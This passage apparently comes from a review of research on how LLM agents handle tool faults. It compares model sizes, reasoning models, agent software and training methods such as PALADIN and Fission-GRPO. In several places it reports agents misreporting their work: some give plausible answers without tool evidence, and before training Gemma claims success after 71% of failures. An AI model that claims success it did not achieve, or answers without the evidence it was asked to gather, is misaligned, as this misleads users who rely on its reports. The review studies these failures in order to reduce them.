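To compare the two model sizes, the researchers divided each run's score with faults by the score of the matching run without them. Both models kept roughly 40% of their fault-free score. The larger model's ratio was 0.009 lower, but the 95% interval runs from 0.39 lower to 0.37 higher, so the larger model could keep nearly twice as much as the smaller one, or almost nothing. The experiment didn't detect a benefit from size but couldn't rule one out, so the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is too strong.

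The tasks also gave a larger model little chance to do better. Without faults, both models averaged between 8.1 and 8.4 on finished runs, so the larger model had no clear advantage even when the tools worked. With faults, every tool usually failed from the first call, so even a better model had no working tool to find.

The scoring added to the problem, because a model could do well under faults by already knowing the answer and could get no credit for handling a failure honestly. When one agent told the user that it couldn't reach the map search and offered to try something else, the judge gave it zero on every measure. Another agent worked out unit conversions from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.3 for task completion.

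When faults were injected, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller model finished 95.6%. Without faults, the gap was about half as large. Of the 30 unfinished runs, 28 hit a 50-minute time limit. Both models ran on a single desktop computer, and the larger one wrote longer outputs, so it may have been too slow to finish in time.

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust but often less consistent from run to run. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in which one they use. But their robustness score also covers reworded requests and changed data formats, and the models differed mainly in how they handled rewording. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether size helps when a tool fails.

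### Reasoning models

Kraishan tested whether models that think before each step notice more faults by comparing the standard and reasoning models in each of three families. The reasoning models could think for up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Kraishan matched 450 pairs of trials by task, fault and repeat number. The table gives the standard model's result first and the reasoning model's second.

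| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.2% → 82.0% | 70.8% → 75.2% | 68.3% → 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 82.5% → 78.6% | 65.9% → 74.6% | 42.1% → 38.9% |
| Qwen3 | 84.0% → 67.5% | 74.8% → 92.6% | 46.6% → 44.2% |
| All pairs, difference in points | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Reasoning models noticed fewer faults and replanned more often, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The small difference in recovery could easily be due to chance (95% interval −9.3 to +4.5 points). Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps it check what a tool returned.

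The scoring method could also explain the higher replanning scores. An agent gets credit for replanning if it misses a wrong value and carries on, but not if it notices a timeout and sensibly repeats the same call. Agents that notice less will therefore tend to score higher on replanning even if they are no better at planning. For Qwen3, the drop in noticing faults (16.6 points) is close in size to the rise in replanning (17.8 points). Reporting replanning scores separately for each kind of fault would help show which explanation is right.

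The drop in noticing could also be smaller than it looks, because the judge could assess only what an agent wrote. A reasoning model may work through a problem in its reasoning and not mention it in its message.

Only the Qwen3 pair shows a clear difference on its own. The gap in noticing faults for Claude Haiku 4.5 is indistinguishable from noise when the analysis includes all of its faulted trials, not just the matched ones. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, which the software never ran, so its results partly reflect a formatting problem. Three pairs of fairly old models are too few to support a general claim that reasoning makes agents less observant, but they do give a buyer a reason not to assume that the reasoning version is safer.

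Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable, which seems to contradict this, but their overall score covers much more than fault handling. It is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is itself the average of three ratios, for tool faults, changed formats and reworded requests. Fault handling therefore makes up one-ninth of the score, so a model that improved from 0.90 to a perfect 1.00 on faults would gain only 0.011 overall.

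The reasoning and non-reasoning models in the comparison also differ in age and size. The reasoning group includes Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, while the other group includes GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024. Only GPT-5.2 appears both with and without extended reasoning. Even so, the reasoning models weren't significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench. Both findings can be true, because a model can estimate its chances of success well and handle reworded requests without being better at spotting a wrong fare.

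### Three kinds of agent software

Iannillo and colleagues ran the same models and tasks with three kinds of agent software. One was the loop that comes with MCP-Bench, the benchmark they used to create their tasks. In this loop, the model writes a plan with a list of tool calls, and the software runs them together. The results and any errors go into a shared record. The model then writes a new plan and states whether to continue.

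The other two, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, are general toolkits for building agents. They return each tool result or error to the model as a message, and the run ends when the model replies without a tool call. None of the three automatically retries a failed tool call, so the model always decides what to do after an error.

The models nevertheless behaved very differently. The table shows what they did immediately after a faulty call, how many faults they encountered per run on average, and how many of the runs with faults they finished.

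| Agent software | Called a different tool | Called the same tool | Stopped calling tools | Faults per run | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench loop | 68% | 21% | 11% | 8.6 | 91–95% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% | 1.8 | 88–95% |

The design of each loop probably explains much of this. A model that has to write a new plan every round will tend to include another tool, whereas one that can end the run by answering can easily stop. Persistence sometimes meant repeating calls that kept failing. Of 38 runs in which an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, 25 used the MCP-Bench loop, and one agent made 12 such calls in a row. In the reasoning examined from this loop, the larger model never identified a fault as permanent and usually suggested that it had used the wrong inputs.

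Faults lowered the average score by 4.26 points with LangChain. The drop was 0.93 points larger with the MCP-Bench loop and 0.84 points larger with OpenAI's toolkit. Iannillo and colleagues rightly call the evidence for these differences suggestive. The *p*-values are 0.048 and 0.074, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Doubling them to correct for just these two comparisons gives about 0.10 and 0.15, so chance is a realistic explanation for both differences.

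The software also affected how many faults each agent encountered, which makes it hard to separate better error handling from lower exposure. Lower exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents with OpenAI's toolkit encountered the fewest faults and still lost almost as much as those with the MCP-Bench loop.

Some of LangChain's lead may come from its agents answering from memory instead of using the tools properly, since an agent that does this loses little when a tool breaks. In 14 of its 150 runs with faults, the LangChain agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from the tools, compared with 9 runs for OpenAI's toolkit and 4 for the MCP-Bench loop. LangChain agents did this just as often when the tools worked. This would be a problem in an agent that has to look up current information, such as today's flights.

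The data are too imprecise to support the paper's broader suggestion that error handling in the software matters more than model size. The interval in the size comparison extends up to 0.39 either way, which is about three points on a fault-free score of 8. Model size could therefore have had an effect several times larger than the one-point differences between kinds of software without this experiment detecting it.

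Experiments that change one part of the software and keep the model the same give much better evidence. Automatic retries, for example, helped a Llama agent handle timeouts in AgentCheck but caused repeated actions in Li's tests when confirmations were lost. The same feature can therefore make an agent more or less resilient, depending on the fault. Comparing whole designs, as Gupta's small test of ReAct and Reflexion did, tells a developer less because it doesn't show which part made the difference.

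### Training on injected failures

Most training data for agents shows tools that work. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built a training set in which they don't. The researchers started with tasks from ToolBench, a large collection of tools and requests, and made examples in four steps:

1. They injected a failure, such as a timeout or garbled data, into a record of an agent at work.
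2. They cut the record off at the first error.
3. They gave GPT-5 the task, the tool descriptions, the error and a dictionary of more than 55 failures with suitable responses.
4. GPT-5 wrote the rest of the record, with a label on each step that dealt with the failure.

One record can produce several examples. In one version, a call times out and the agent waits before trying again. In another, the same call returns garbled data and the agent checks the format, repeats the call or switches tools. Some examples end with the agent explaining why it can't continue, such as after repeated permission errors. The full set has about 50,000 records, 80% of which contain failures. The other 20% show ordinary successful work, so that the model keeps its ability to use working tools.

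The training minimises

*L* = *L*_all + *λL*_recovery

where *L*_all measures how badly the model predicts the example text, *L*_recovery measures the same thing for the labelled recovery steps only, and *λ* sets how much extra weight those steps get. The written recoveries matter. Vuddanti and colleagues report that models trained on the failures without them tended to retry once and seldom learned to change plan or switch tools.

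The finished agent also uses stored examples of failures while it works. When an error occurs, the software finds the most similar example, and the agent follows the response that goes with it. With Gemma-3-12B, the recovery rate (the share of failures from which the agent recovered) rose from 23.75% to 89.86%, according to the paper's abstract, though the results table gives 89.68%. The table below shows the effect of the lookup separately. Its third column shows a comparison method based on an earlier system called CRITIC, which Vuddanti and colleagues rebuilt. In that method, a critic model reviews each tool call and directs the agent to a set of prepared responses when it finds an error.

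| Model | Original model | Original model with critic and prepared responses | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training alone greatly helped all four models. For Gemma, it accounts for about 38 of the 66 points gained, and the lookup adds the other 28. But the critic and prepared responses helped each model more than training without the lookup did. A developer who can't train a model could therefore get much of the benefit by telling the agent how to handle each kind of error, much as Woo and colleagues did by adding advice to error messages.

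The training also made agents less likely to claim success after failing. Gemma did so after 71% of failures before the training and after about 17% with the full method. Finishing the work took modestly more steps, with Gemma's average run growing from about 2.1 steps to 3.2.

These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries that the models learned from, simulated the tools in the test, and graded the results using guidelines that list the expected responses. A model trained to imitate GPT-5's recoveries has an advantage here. A test with real tools, or at least a different grader, would show how much of the gain depends on using GPT-5 for both training and testing.

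It is also unclear whether the agents can handle kinds of failure they didn't meet in training. They kept 95.2% of their recovery performance on new tools, but the errors came from the same seven categories as before. Vuddanti and colleagues built a separate test with errors missing from the dictionary, but the recovery rates in the text for that test match those from the main test for all four models, to within rounding. Four such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the figures can't count as separate evidence.

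Silent faults would be a particularly hard test, because the lookup starts only when the agent or its software detects an error. If the flight search returns a plausible but wrong fare, there is no error to trigger the lookup. The examples in the paper's main list of failures are almost all visible ones, such as server errors, rate limits and data in the wrong format.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

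Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the scores. They build on GRPO, a method that samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each with the group's average. If an attempt earns reward *R*, and the group has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its advantage is

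*A* = (*R* − *μ*) ÷ (*σ* + *ε*)

where *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. The training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight attempts in a group fail equally badly, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Even when some succeed, a low score discourages the wrong call without showing the model how to put it right.

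Fission-GRPO turns each failed attempt into a new training exercise. If the model passes the wrong status when searching for support tickets, for example, the training program adds the failed call and an error message to the conversation, then samples a new group of attempts from that point. The group usually contains both good and bad recoveries for the model to learn from. The program uses the most recent failures first, because an improving model soon stops making its old mistakes.

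A second model, the error simulator, generates most of the error messages. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-32B for this on about 2,000 failed calls with messages written by Claude Sonnet 4. The simulator receives both the failed call and the correct one, and is meant to describe the problem as a real tool might, without giving away the answer. For calls in an invalid format, the program uses fixed messages instead.

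In a human check, 96% of the simulator's messages didn't reveal the answer. The standard may have been too lenient, because the paper's example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", names the correct value. Some real tools return equally specific messages, but many return only "invalid request", and a model trained on precise messages may struggle with vague ones.

Training improved Qwen3-8B modestly. Its recovery rate on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks rose by 5.7 percentage points, and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. Before the training, it recovered from about 20% of its errors, compared with more than 50% for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues modelled their training tools on those in the Berkeley leaderboard, so the results on τ-bench and τ²-bench, which use different tools, are better evidence that the recovery skill transfers.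 The method scored highest in most settings on those two benchmarks, with a gain of up to 17.4% on τ-bench's shop tasks.

But this shows transfer to new tools rather than to new faults. The simulator responds to the model's own mistakes, and the tests described in the paper don't break any tools. The training is most relevant to a renamed parameter, where the agent has to correct its call after an error. It gives no practice with a missing tool or a wrong result. After a timeout, repeating the same call is often right, and a model rewarded only for changing its calls could become less likely to retry.

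### Practice in noisy environments

Developers can also train agents with faults injected into their environment. In Gan and colleagues' phone tests, roughly half of the gain from training with pop-ups may have come from a general improvement in using a phone, because success on ordinary tasks rose too. Training with redirections produced a much smaller gain, with no sign that the model learned anything specific about them.

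OpenAI trained GPT-5 with disabled and failing tools, but the results have a similar limitation because the later tests closely resembled the training. In both cases, the models improved on the faults they were trained on, but the results don't show how they would handle different ones.

The behavior that training rewards matters as much as the faults it includes. Chen and colleagues did not reward agents for stopping when they trained them with Bench2Robust, whereas PALADIN's examples include justified stops. Agents could learn to continue when they should stop under the first approach, or to stop too soon under the second.

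Researchers could test transfer directly by training one copy of a model on timeouts and missing tools and another on the same number of ordinary tasks, then giving both copies tool results that are wrong but carry no error message. They would also need to test both copies without faults, because an agent trained on constant failures may start to distrust tools that work.
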